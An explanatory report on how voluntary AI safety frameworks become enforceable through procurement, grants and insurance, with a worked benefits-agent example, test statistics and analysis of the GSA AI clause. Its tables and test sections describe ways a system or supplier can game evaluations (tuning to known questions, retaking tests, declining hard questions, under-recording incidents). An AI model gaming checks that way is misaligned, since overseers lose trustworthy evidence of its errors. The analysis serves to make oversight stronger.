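# How voluntary AI safety frameworks become binding through contracts, grants and insurance

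## The frameworks and the ways a voluntary text comes to bind

A voluntary AI safety framework is a published text on managing the risks of artificial intelligence that no law obliges anyone to follow. Government agencies, standards bodies and AI developers have all issued them. When a framework is first published, a company can ignore it without having to explain why. But a government agency may later write the framework into a contract, a research funder may include it in the terms of a grant, or an insurer may make it a term of a policy. A corporate customer may also send a questionnaire about it and rely on the answers. The company can then lose a payment, an insurance claim or a lawsuit over the framework.

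The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the best-known American framework. It says that organisations need accountability, a suitable culture and the right incentives, and that using the framework alone will not provide them. Buyers, funders and insurers can provide an incentive, but they find it harder to provide precision, and the texts they borrow vary a good deal in how precise they are.

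### What the texts ask for and leave open

The NIST AI RMF, which Congress ordered in 2020 and NIST released in January 2023, is a general risk framework for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It has four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability across the organisation. Map covers working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure means testing the system and tracking its risks, and Manage means deciding what to do about them, including how to respond when something fails. The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, nearly all worded as results an organisation should reach. One under Manage reads, "Incidents and errors are communicated to relevant AI actors, including affected communities" (AGORA's archive copy, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*).

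Few people would object to that, but the sentence sets no deadline or threshold of seriousness, and it doesn't say who the relevant actors are. A company could claim to meet it by writing to every affected user within a day, or by posting a summary on its website once a year.

NIST left this room on purpose. It set out to write a "catalog of outcomes" and avoid uniform requirements, and it lets users choose which categories to apply. The framework also sets no level of acceptable risk, so each organisation defines its own tolerance and manages to it. NIST came closest to a fixed limit in a passage on unacceptable risk, which advises an organisation to safely stop developing and using a system that is already doing severe harm, or could cause a catastrophe, until it can manage the danger. The organisation still judges whether its system poses such a risk and when the danger is manageable.

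No certificate exists for the AI RMF, so it is hard to say what "compliance" with it means. *United States*, a 2024 Baker McKenzie client note on the framework, proposes a laborious method in which an organisation goes through every suggested action in the Playbook, NIST's companion volume, records whether each one is relevant and why, and lists what it does about those that are. The resulting file is good evidence that somebody considered the risks, but much weaker evidence that the risks are low.

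ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023, by contrast sets requirements, mostly worded with "shall". They cover an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which it runs its AI work. The sample text in *Information technology*, a listing by the standards retailer iTeh Standards, requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. It also requires the organisation to assess and treat its AI risks, assess the impact of its systems on people and society, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Mohandas counts 38 further controls under nine objectives in an annex, and notes that an organisation may leave controls out if it gives its reasons in a document called the statement of applicability.

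Outside auditors can certify the result. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

The "shall" requirements are firmer than anything in the AI RMF, but they govern process. The organisation draws the boundary of its own management system, so a certificate may cover one product line but not the one a customer is buying. The organisation also sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way of managing risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that a certificate attests to a documented and audited process, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. A buyer who cares about one system therefore needs the scope statement and the statement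 of applicability as well as the certificate.

European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged in March 2026. The adoption obliges national standards bodies to publish the text as a national standard, but it does not make the standard a legal requirement for companies. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not give a company the legal presumption that it meets the EU's AI Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that this presumption will attach to separate standards that European committees are still drafting.

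Leading AI developers write their own frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In such a framework, a developer names capabilities it would consider dangerous, such as giving real help to somebody building a biological weapon or automating AI research, and describes how it will test new models for them. It also commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a threshold: tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), limits on release and, in some versions, a halt to development.

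These policies deal with severe harms that the general frameworks barely specify, and they are more concrete about when a developer must act. They also leave almost everything to the developer, which sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy. OpenAI's April 2025 version, for example, reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but largely lets them choose the thresholds and tests. Frontier safety frameworks are also little help with ordinary failures, since a model that passes every test for weapons knowledge can still give a pensioner the wrong filing date.

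### Five legal operations

Incorporation by reference makes an outside document part of a contract by naming it there instead of copying out its text. One clear sentence is enough, and a court then reads the document as if its words were in the contract. In *Northrop Grumman Information Technology v. United States* (2008), the federal appeals court that hears government contract disputes required language that leaves no real doubt about which document the parties meant or whether they meant to incorporate it. A favorable mention of the NIST AI RMF in a contract's preamble may well not meet that standard.

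A contract that names a document also takes on its weaknesses. A "shall" in ISO/IEC 42001 becomes a duty, but an AI RMF outcome that users may choose or skip stays optional unless the contract itself makes it compulsory. NIST states on its web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* that version 1.0 "is being revised", so a three-year contract that names the framework without a version number risks a dispute about which text applies. In ISO/IEC 42001, a dated reference to another document means that edition only, and an undated one means the latest. A contract likewise needs to specify either a fixed edition or the latest one.

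A representation is a statement of fact that the other side relies on when it signs, pays or insures, and that has legal consequences if false. A company breaks a promise by later failing to perform, but a representation can be false on the day the company makes it, before anything has gone wrong with the product. Many representations about AI risk are attestations, which are signed statements by a supplier that it meets a requirement, made without an outside check. Vague underlying texts make representations harder to disprove: "We align with the NIST AI RMF" is hard to prove false, while "Our ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers this product" can be checked against the certificate.

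A voluntary framework becomes a requirement when compliance is a condition of award or payment. Two bills before Congress in 2023 and 2024 would have required suppliers to attest compliance with the AI RMF to be eligible for federal AI contracts, according to Mayer Brown's *Bills in US Congress Would Require Federal Agencies and Vendors to Implement* (2024). Contract language would also have required actions "consistent with the Framework", but the bills did not specify those actions. The bills lapsed when that Congress ended. An agency can still set terms for its own purchases without such a statute, and the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, has drafted its own AI clause.

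Insurers use frameworks both in underwriting and in the policy itself. During underwriting, when the insurer decides whether to cover a risk and at what price, the applicant's answers about its practices count as representations. The policy may then add a continuing condition, such as keeping a stated safeguard switched on. Some insurers look to a purpose-made standard such as AIUC-1, which covers AI agents. Unlike a buyer, an insurer already holds the money, so it can refuse a claim and leave the insured to sue.

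Flow-down is a duty on a main contractor or grant recipient to impose the same terms on those below it. It is needed because a contract ordinarily binds only the parties who sign it, so an agency that buys from a contractor has no agreement with the contractor's suppliers. Flow-down is weakest when a small company has to pass terms to a large one. A start-up that rents a model on a developer's standard terms is unlikely to be able to change them, and NIST warned in the AI RMF that the developer may not be open about the risk metrics it used.

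American law gives each operation its own enforcers and remedies.

| Operation | Who can enforce it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | The other party to the contract; rarely the people the system serves | A demand to cure the breach, damages, termination |
| Representation | Whoever relied on it; where federal money is at stake, also the Justice Department and whistleblowers | Cancellation of the contract or damages; for knowingly false claims on federal money, three times the government's loss plus penalties |
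| Condition of award or payment | The agency or funder; a losing bidder can challenge an award | Rejection of the bid, withheld or reclaimed money, termination, in serious cases a bar on future awards |
| Condition of insurance cover | The insurer | Refusal of the claim, or cancellation of the policy from its start where the application was false |
| Flow-down | Each buyer, against the party directly below it | Ordinary contract remedies at each link, with the main contractor still answerable to the agency |

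The people an AI system affects hardly appear in that table. Someone who loses a benefit after bad advice from an AI agent can rarely sue to enforce a framework that an agency wrote into its contract, though they may have a claim under other law.

### Legal and practical obligation

Until a company signs, certifies or answers something, the pressure on it is practical. It may refuse, but it then loses the sale or the insurance cover. This pressure can be strong in banking. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examiners evaluating banks' use of AI, and its components include third-party and vendor risk (OCC, 2026). Examiners' questions to a bank therefore lead the bank to question its suppliers. A supplier that declines to answer breaks no law but gives the bank a reason to buy elsewhere. Certificates work in the same way. *Global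 AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists procurement requirements among the uses of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, though the standard does not compel anyone to hold one.

When a supplier under commercial pressure signs a contract with a term it would have refused if it could, that term is as enforceable as any other. Companies can therefore become legally bound to do things they never planned to do. Courts seldom accept weaker bargaining power as an excuse in contracts between businesses.

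A voluntary text can also acquire legal weight without any agreement. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that a NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, agencies and plaintiffs judging whether a company took enough care. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as Baker McKenzie summarised it, offered companies that complied with the AI RMF a defence against enforcement. Nobody could sue a company merely for ignoring either framework, but a company that had followed it would have a stronger defence if something else went wrong.

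Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, while leaving existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The OCC's framework uses the new term. NIST's topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the AI Risk Management Framework by its old name the day after the order. A contract that has to use both terms would do well to define them as synonyms.

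### The example supplier

An invented supplier illustrates the routes. It has 60 employees and annual revenue of $9 million. It sells an AI agent that answers questions about public benefits, such as who qualifies, which forms to send and when a payment will arrive. The agent runs on a large language model that the supplier rents from another firm on that firm's standard terms. The supplier has no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

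Its largest customer is a federal benefits agency, whose three-year, $10 million contract provides more than a third of the supplier's revenue each year. A bank uses the same agent to answer account holders who ask about benefit payments. A federal research grant of $800,000 over two years pays the supplier and a university partner to study where the agent misleads people with unusual circumstances. A liability policy with a limit of $5 million covers claims that the agent's errors caused financial loss, and it comes up for renewal every year.

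The NIST AI RMF comes to bind this supplier in four ways. The agency's contract incorporates version 1.0 and requires the supplier to achieve its outcomes, so the framework's sentence about communicating incidents becomes a term that the agency can enforce by terminating the contract. The bank asks in a questionnaire whether the supplier follows the framework. A sales manager ticks "yes", and the answer becomes a representation when the bank attaches the questionnaire to its own contract. Under the grant agreement, the supplier receives the second year's money only if it has a risk plan built on the framework's four functions, and it must put the same condition on the university. The insurer asks on its application form whether the supplier tracks AI incidents and tells those affected. The finance director's answer helps to set the premium and could later lead to the supplier losing its cover.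 Four people at the supplier handled these documents, perhaps without speaking to one another, but they all relied on the same incident log, which one engineer keeps in a spreadsheet.

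## Turning a framework into requirements that can be checked

Suppose the example supplier's agent gives hundreds of people the wrong filing date, and the benefits agency wants to end the contract. The contract requires the supplier to achieve the outcomes of the NIST AI RMF, so the agency has to show which outcome the supplier missed. That will be hard, because the framework lets users choose among its categories, and the supplier can reply that it chose others. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists the outcomes, also states that its actions "do not constitute a checklist".

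Even the firmer outcomes leave room for discretion. One under Measure requires an organisation to demonstrate that its system is safe and that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", but the organisation sets that tolerance itself. Another lets it leave a risk unmeasured if it documents the omission. A passage in AGORA's copy of the framework leaves metrics and their "precise threshold values" to human judgment, without specifying whose. NIST allowed this discretion because it found no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk, and it warned that people can oversimplify or game existing measures.

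An agency could enforce a clause that requires a supplier to "follow the NIST AI RMF" against a company with no policy, tests or records. If the company has done some work, the clause would mostly lead to a dispute between expert witnesses over whether that work is enough. To make the clause easier to enforce in that case, the drafter has to choose the outcomes that matter for this purchase and define what counts as failing each one.

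### Four kinds of requirement

A drafter can require a supplier to have a process, produce a document, pass a test or achieve a result.

| Requirement | Cost of checking | What it misses | How a supplier can meet it without being safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a process | Low: read the procedure and a few records of its use | Whether the process finds faults or stops a bad release | Adopt a procedure that every release passes |
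| Produce a document | Very low to confirm that it arrived, much higher to judge whether it is accurate | Whatever the writer left out | Fill in a template, or have a language model fill it in |
| Pass a test | Moderate to high: experts must choose questions and mark answers, and do it again after changes | Rare failures, and anything the questions don't cover | Tune the system to known questions, retake the test until it passes, or decline hard questions |
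| Achieve a result | High and continuing: somebody must sample live use and work out the right answers | Harm that nobody notices | Record fewer incidents, call errors minor, or turn away difficult users |

Buyers are tempted to require processes and documents because these are easy to check. Suppliers like such requirements too, because a company has full control over its paperwork but only partial control over its results. For decades, researchers have studied the resulting gap between certification and practice under older management standards.

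The one real advantage of documents is that a false statement in a test report is a representation the buyer can act on. Common templates may make omissions easier to spot, but a good template also makes it easier to produce a convincing document about a poor system. NIST was collecting comments until September 2026 on draft templates for public-facing AI documentation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

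### One outcome written four ways

NIST advises organisations to test AI systems before deployment and regularly in operation. A slightly more specific outcome, under Measure, is that the organisation measures its system's performance and demonstrates it "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". To turn that into a requirement for the benefits agent, the parties first need to define failure. Here, a material error is a statement about eligibility, amounts, documents or deadlines that contradicts the agency's current rules and could cause somebody to lose a benefit or receive it late. The parties will probably argue over this definition most, because every number below depends on it.

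As a process requirement, the outcome might read:

> Before releasing a new version of the agent, the supplier shall test it under a written procedure. A named manager who did not build that version shall approve or refuse the release.

The agency can check this requirement in an afternoon, but the supplier can meet it by testing with ten easy questions and having the finance director sign the form. A good follow-up question is when the manager last refused a release.

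As a document requirement:

> At least ten working days before each release, the supplier shall give the agency a report containing every test question, the marking rules, every result, and the situations in which the supplier has not shown that the agent works.

The agency can now see that the questions were easy, but it still has no grounds to stop the release, because even a report of forty material errors satisfies the clause.

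As a test requirement:

> Before each release, the agency shall test the new version on 300 questions that the supplier has not used to adjust the agent, drawn at random from the previous month's enquiries. The version passes if benefits officers find no material error and the agent refers no more than 30 questions to a human.

The limit on referrals is necessary because the agent could otherwise avoid every error by telling everybody to ring the office. If an officer needs ten minutes to check each answer, marking takes 50 hours. The promise not to tune the agent to the test questions is the weak point, because the supplier holds the logs of those enquiries and the agency can't easily tell what the supplier's engineers did with them.

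As a result requirement:

> Each quarter the agency shall review 1,000 of the agent's live answers, chosen at random. The supplier is in breach if more than 15 contain a material error.

At the same ten minutes each, this review takes 167 hours a quarter, or about four weeks of one officer's time. A target of 1% would suggest a limit of 10 errors, but the limit is 15 to allow for chance. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 1% would exceed that limit in fewer than 5% of quarters, while one with a 2% rate would exceed it in about 85%. Uncertain results favour the supplier in this review, whereas they favour the agency in the test before release. The review finds errors only after people have received the advice. If the agency changes a rule without telling the supplier, the agent will give wrong advice through no fault of the supplier's. The supplier will want an exception for such errors,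 which the agency should keep narrow.

For this purchase, the test and the quarterly review together are probably worth the money. At $60 an hour, the reviews cost about $40,000 a year, a little over 1% of what the agency pays the supplier, and each test costs another $3,000. The report is worth keeping as evidence. The process clause adds the least, although a busy contracts office is most likely to write that one.

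### What 300 clean runs support

An agent that passes the test can still make errors. If it fails on a fraction *p* of questions and each run is independent, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^300. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 4.9%, and it is lower when *p* is higher. Zero failures in 300 independent runs therefore supports a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence.

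Under the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* runs with no failures is about 3/*n*. To support a rate below 0.1%, the agency would need about 3,000 such runs and 500 hours of marking. Whether 1% is good enough depends on volume. If the agent answers 200,000 questions a year, a 1% failure rate means 2,000 material errors.

Good agents will often fail this test too. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of answering 300 questions without a failure. The supplier may reasonably ask for an allowance of one failure, but the agency then needs 473 questions to support the same conclusion, and 628 if it allows two. The parties have to agree on the allowance before the test starts. They also need a rule for retakes, because an agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with fresh questions.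 The contract should require the supplier to disclose every attempt and explain what it fixed before each new one.

The runs' independence matters as much as their number. A supplier could put 30 questions to the agent ten times each and report 300 runs. If the agent answers a given question the same way every time, the agency has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is nearly 10%.

### When the model or the users change

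The calculation applies to one version of the agent and one mix of questions. When the developer replaces the underlying model, the 300 runs come from a system no longer in use. The new model may well be better, but the old runs are no evidence of that, and a model that improves on average can get worse at applying one programme's rules on savings. Changing the agent's instructions or its database of benefit rules raises the same problem.

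A change in users can have the same effect with no change to the software. Suppose the agent fails on 0.1% of ordinary questions but on 10% of questions from people with irregular earnings. If those people ask 2% of the questions, the overall failure rate is 0.3%, and the agent has a fair chance of passing. The agency then opens the service to gig workers, and the share rises to 15%, which raises the overall failure rate to 1.6%. The original test had too few questions from this group to reveal the problem reliably. Only about six of its 300 questions came from the group, and even if the agent answered all six correctly, its failure rate for the group could be almost 40%. The framework recommends test sets that represent expected use, and mentions breaking results down by segment. An agency that worries about a particular group should test the agent separately on questions from that group.

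So the contract needs a list of events that trigger a retest. For the benefits agent, these might be a new underlying model, a change to the agent's instructions or rules database, a new benefit programme, a user group whose share of enquiries has doubled, a failed quarterly review, or twelve months without a test. Retesting everything after each small edit would be wasteful and discourage the supplier from fixing problems. A set of 60 questions is a sensible compromise for minor changes, although 60 runs without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 5%.

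### Versions, efforts and thresholds

A contract that names a fixed version of a framework gives both sides a text they can read before signing, but that text will become outdated. A contract that names the framework "as amended" stays current, but it lets an outsider change the terms. NIST numbers major and minor revisions of the AI RMF separately, planned a formal review no later than 2028, and intended to update the Playbook much more often. The current revision is partly political. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Version 1.0 has a category under Govern on workforce diversity and accessibility, which such a revision could remove or rewrite. Under "as amended", the supplier's duties would then change too, whether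 or not the agency buying from it wanted that.

It is safer to specify one version of the framework and let the parties adopt a later one in writing, with time to adapt and a way to settle the extra cost. Because federal agencies are now renaming AI, it also helps to cite the document's number, NIST AI 100-1, alongside its title.

The drafter also chooses between "reasonable efforts", which the General Services Administration's draft clause uses, and a threshold. Under reasonable efforts, a supplier can miss the goal without breaching the contract, and a dispute is about what a sensible company would have done rather than about a count, as it would be under a threshold. Suppliers will charge more for a threshold or bargain for a looser one, and they will focus their work on whatever the number covers. A threshold suits material errors, because benefits officers can recognise them. For a risk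 that nobody yet knows how to measure, a duty of reasonable efforts, preferably with named steps the supplier must take, is better than an invented number.

### When a developer rewrites its own framework

The amendment problem is most serious for frontier safety frameworks, because the company that makes the promise also controls the text. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. The designated officer also makes judgment calls about what the policy means.

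On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with version 3.0. Earlier versions had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if they did not. The new version dropped this commitment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. The new version also moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop states from stealing model weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had in place. It released four more versions by July, two of which revised the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic said "has proven difficult to operationalize".

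If a customer had signed a contract in January 2026 that required Anthropic to follow its policy "as amended", the customer would have had no pause commitment to enforce by March. A contract fixed to the previous version would have kept the commitment, but also a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

A smaller revision in May 2025, which would have been easier to miss, narrowed the range of attackers that Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, because Anthropic reasoned that the threats in question did not depend much on them. A contract that required "ASL-3 security" would have required less protection after the revision, even though its wording had not changed.

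One can argue for letting developers revise their frameworks. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and that burdensome consequences at each threshold gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached one. Williams and Freund came to think that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow, though they noted that the new transparency measures still rely largely on self-reporting. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic still paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause is to the company's credit, but the policy gave customers no right to demand it and gives them no right to object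 when it ends.

A developer can also narrow a promise without editing it. In February 2026, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had then released it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report released with the model. In August, after early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the "Critical" cyber threshold, OpenAI began rewriting the framework itself, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).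 It strengthened its monitoring at the same time, so the rewrite need not mean weaker safeguards, but a customer relying on the old threshold would have had to wait to find out whether it did.

A customer with enough bargaining power can attach a dated copy of the policy to the contract and write the commitments it cares about into the contract in full. It can also require notice of changes, the right to end the contract if a change weakens a named safeguard, and someone other than the developer to settle disputes over meaning. The example supplier rents its model on standard terms and will get none of this, so it would be unwise for the supplier to promise the agency that the developer will keep to its framework. The supplier can promise to record which model version the agent runs on and to ask the agent 300 new questions when that version changes.

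## Writing the requirement into a government contract

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates standing contracts that other federal agencies can order from. Its clause for buying large language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026. If the benefits agency orders the example supplier's agent through one of those contracts, the clause will govern the order, regardless of what the agency and supplier have agreed about the NIST AI RMF.

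The clause is a good example because GSA published its drafts and suppliers objected to them publicly, so readers can compare the objections with the changes. Much of the clause concerns data, which may surprise readers who expect it to focus on safety.

### How GSA adopted the clause

GSA circulated a first draft of the AI clause in January 2026 and another in March, according to Holland & Knight (2026). It planned to use a routine update to add the March text, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts held by thousands of suppliers. GSA then extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the clause to a later update, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). In June it published a revised draft in the Federal Register. GSA had received more than 75 comments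 by the August deadline, and it issued the final text as a class deviation at the end of September.

A class deviation lets an agency depart from its published acquisition regulations for a whole category of contracts without amending them first. GSA (2026) tells its staff to follow the deviation text instead of the codified regulation. The clause remains policy until GSA rescinds it or codifies it through formal rulemaking (Will, 2026).

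In a formal rulemaking, GSA would publish a proposed rule, take comments again and enter the final text in the Code of Federal Regulations. Codified text is harder to change, although GSA could deviate from it too. Suppliers have already had two rounds of comments, so the main benefit would probably be a public explanation of GSA's choices. GSA explains little in the memo that carries the deviation. It does not expect to post a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text, and in the July version of the memo it encouraged readers to make their own with AI tools. GSA could also use a rulemaking to answer the software company Palantir, which argued that GSA has no independent authority to issue a government-wide rule on AI.

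The difference matters less for a supplier that has already signed. Even if GSA rescinded the deviation, the clause would stay in existing contracts until the parties removed it.

Contracting officers can choose to add the clause to existing contracts, and GSA planned to include it in the Schedule update of 6 November 2026. In these updates, GSA sends every contract holder a mass modification to accept. Bradley (2026), writing about an earlier planned update, gave the deadline as 60 days, which would run to 5 January 2027 if GSA kept to the November date. Bradley thought this too short for a company to list every AI system it uses and check each licence for conflicts. The example supplier could make its list in an afternoon, but its difficulty is the developer's standard terms, which would be the same after another 60 days.

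### From coverage to cancellation

The clause covers purchases of a language model, chatbot, agent or similar product if the model is a material feature and government data goes into it or comes out of it. The law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, describes the clause as "self-deleting" where a contractor uses a model only in its internal systems. The clause plainly covers the benefits agent. It probably doesn't cover the coding assistant that the supplier's engineers use, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. A mistake by that assistant could still reach the public through the agent. The clause is meant for GSA's own government-wide contracts, which Alston & Bird lists as the Schedule, the government-wide acquisition contracts and OASIS+, a services programme. An agency that buys through its own contract has to write its own terms.

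The clause prevails over any conflicting supplier policies, terms of service or click-through agreements. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) treated this rule as a break with GSA's past practice when it appeared in the March draft. The rule settles conflicts between the agency and the supplier, but the supplier is still bound by its separate agreement with the model's developer, who has signed nothing with the agency. If the clause requires something that the developer's terms forbid, the supplier will breach one contract or the other.

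Flow-down is supposed to close that gap by requiring the supplier to pass the clause to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model processing government data. The developer almost certainly counts, because every enquiry to the benefits agent goes to its model. The supplier must use best efforts to vet these subcontractors, and it shows compliance by providing its flow-down terms, signed attestations from subcontractors and records of its checks. An agency can collect all of these documents without learning how the model behaves.

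The supplier remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must pass its terms on to the developer, even if it has made its best efforts at vetting. If the developer won't accept them, the supplier can look for a version of the model sold on government terms, change models or decline the order, because accepting the order without the developer's agreement would put the supplier in breach from the first day.

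The supplier must also notify the contracting officer of a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. This might not cover the earlier example, in which the agent gives hundreds of people the wrong filing date. The clause requires only reasonable efforts at accuracy, so wrong answers are not necessarily a violation, and the supplier could conclude that it has nothing to report. If the supplier gave a maintenance company far more access to the agency's data than the work required, it would have to report that within the 72 hours. An agency that wants prompt notice of wrong advice has to require it in the order.

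The supplier has a separate deadline of seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias or makes answers less truthful. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and the harm found. The seven days start when the supplier identifies the change, so the agency gets no advance warning.

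The benefits agent answers 200,000 questions a year, or about 3,800 a week. If the developer changes the model and the supplier notices three weeks later, then takes the full seven days to report it, the agent will have answered about 15,000 questions before the agency is told. At a 2% error rate, about 300 of those answers would contain a material error. A supplier that never retests may never notice the change, so the duty falls most heavily on companies that look for problems. The retest triggers discussed earlier would correct this, provided the agency adds them to the contract.

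The clause gives the agency more protection when a replacement is planned. Before the supplier discontinues or replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new versions at the same time. The minimum period is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. In 30 days, one benefits officer has about 170 working hours, enough to mark the 300-question test three times. The agency would need to mark 3,000 questions to support a claim that the error rate is below 0.1%, and that would keep three officers busy for the whole 30 days.

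Because the example supplier doesn't control when its model retires, the clause requires it to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. Zava gives a recent case in which Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. Under the clause, a supplier would have had to tell its agency by 7 October, leaving 54 days, which is enough for a 30-day test if somebody has already written the questions.

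The agency may run its own automated benchmarks at any time on the version of the system that its staff or the public use. It may test for factors including bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". This right is more useful than another test report from the supplier, because the supplier cannot tune the system to questions it has never seen. Parker Poe (2026) noted that the June draft let the government keep its benchmarks secret unless it took adverse action. That seems a fair compromise, because a supplier needs to know what failed in order to fix it.

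The clause sets no pass mark, however. An agency could find material errors in 4% of answers and still have to argue about whether the supplier made reasonable efforts. In practice, the agency's stronger power is suspension, since the government may stop using the model "at any time" without proving a breach. A supplier that charges per answer would immediately lose its income, but one with an annual subscription may still be paid, depending on the order.

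If the agency terminates an order for cause, it can charge the supplier for taking the system out of service (decommissioning), up to a cap of 25% of the value of that order. If the benefits contract were a single $10 million order, the cap would be $2.5 million, more than a quarter of the supplier's annual revenue. If the agency placed a separate order each year, the cap would be about $830,000, so a small supplier has good reason to ask for annual orders. The cap doesn't limit any other claims the agency may have after a termination for cause.

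### What the comments changed

The main terms moved a long way in seven months, though not always in the suppliers' favour.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Contracts for AI capabilities, including AI the contractor uses to perform them | Language models that process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, expressly including document and productivity tools |
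| Foreign AI | Banned, down to the components | A preference for models that US-incorporated companies develop and run | Origin requirements remain, but contractors need not pass them down for fully open models or open-source components |
| Companies below the main contractor | The contractor answers for every service provider | Four defined roles, each with its own companion clause | Subcontractors that handle government data |
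| Suspension | Until the supplier deals with performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap that the contracting officer fills in | 25% of the affected order |

By June, GSA had already replaced its ban on foreign AI with a preference, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the softer approach but wanted a phased start and relief from flow-down duties that developers of open-weight models could not meet. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found that the June draft had a narrower trigger but a wider contractual reach than the March draft.

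The sharpest objections to the June draft concerned who is responsible when one company publishes a model and another runs it. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported objections from both Nvidia and Palantir. Nvidia argued that a company publishing an open model might never see the government's data, and so could not carry out duties to protect it. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's system does.

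Both had a point, but if GSA had accepted both in full, nobody would have been answerable to the agency for the model. The final clause largely adopts Nvidia's principle that duties should follow the data, and it keeps the main contractor responsible. Palantir got a softer standard for vetting its suppliers. The exemption from foreign-control terms covers fully open models but not open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters but not the training data and code.

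Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University proposed at a July hearing that the clause protect records of the government's AI use if, taken together, they reveal how the government works. The final definition of "government usage context" closely resembles her test. In the benefits case, the definition could cover logs showing a surge of questions about one programme, even with every name removed.

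GSA also cut most of its "unbiased AI" language. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Will (2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the result a significant improvement. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thought several terms could keep technology companies out of the public sector.

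The terms most closely related to safety changed little between the March draft and the final clause. The draft already included the 30-day and 15-day windows, the seven-day notice and the government's right to run its own benchmarks. GSA mostly loosened the safety terms it did change. For example, suppliers had to provide tools for automated testing under the draft, but need only make their best efforts to do so under the final clause.

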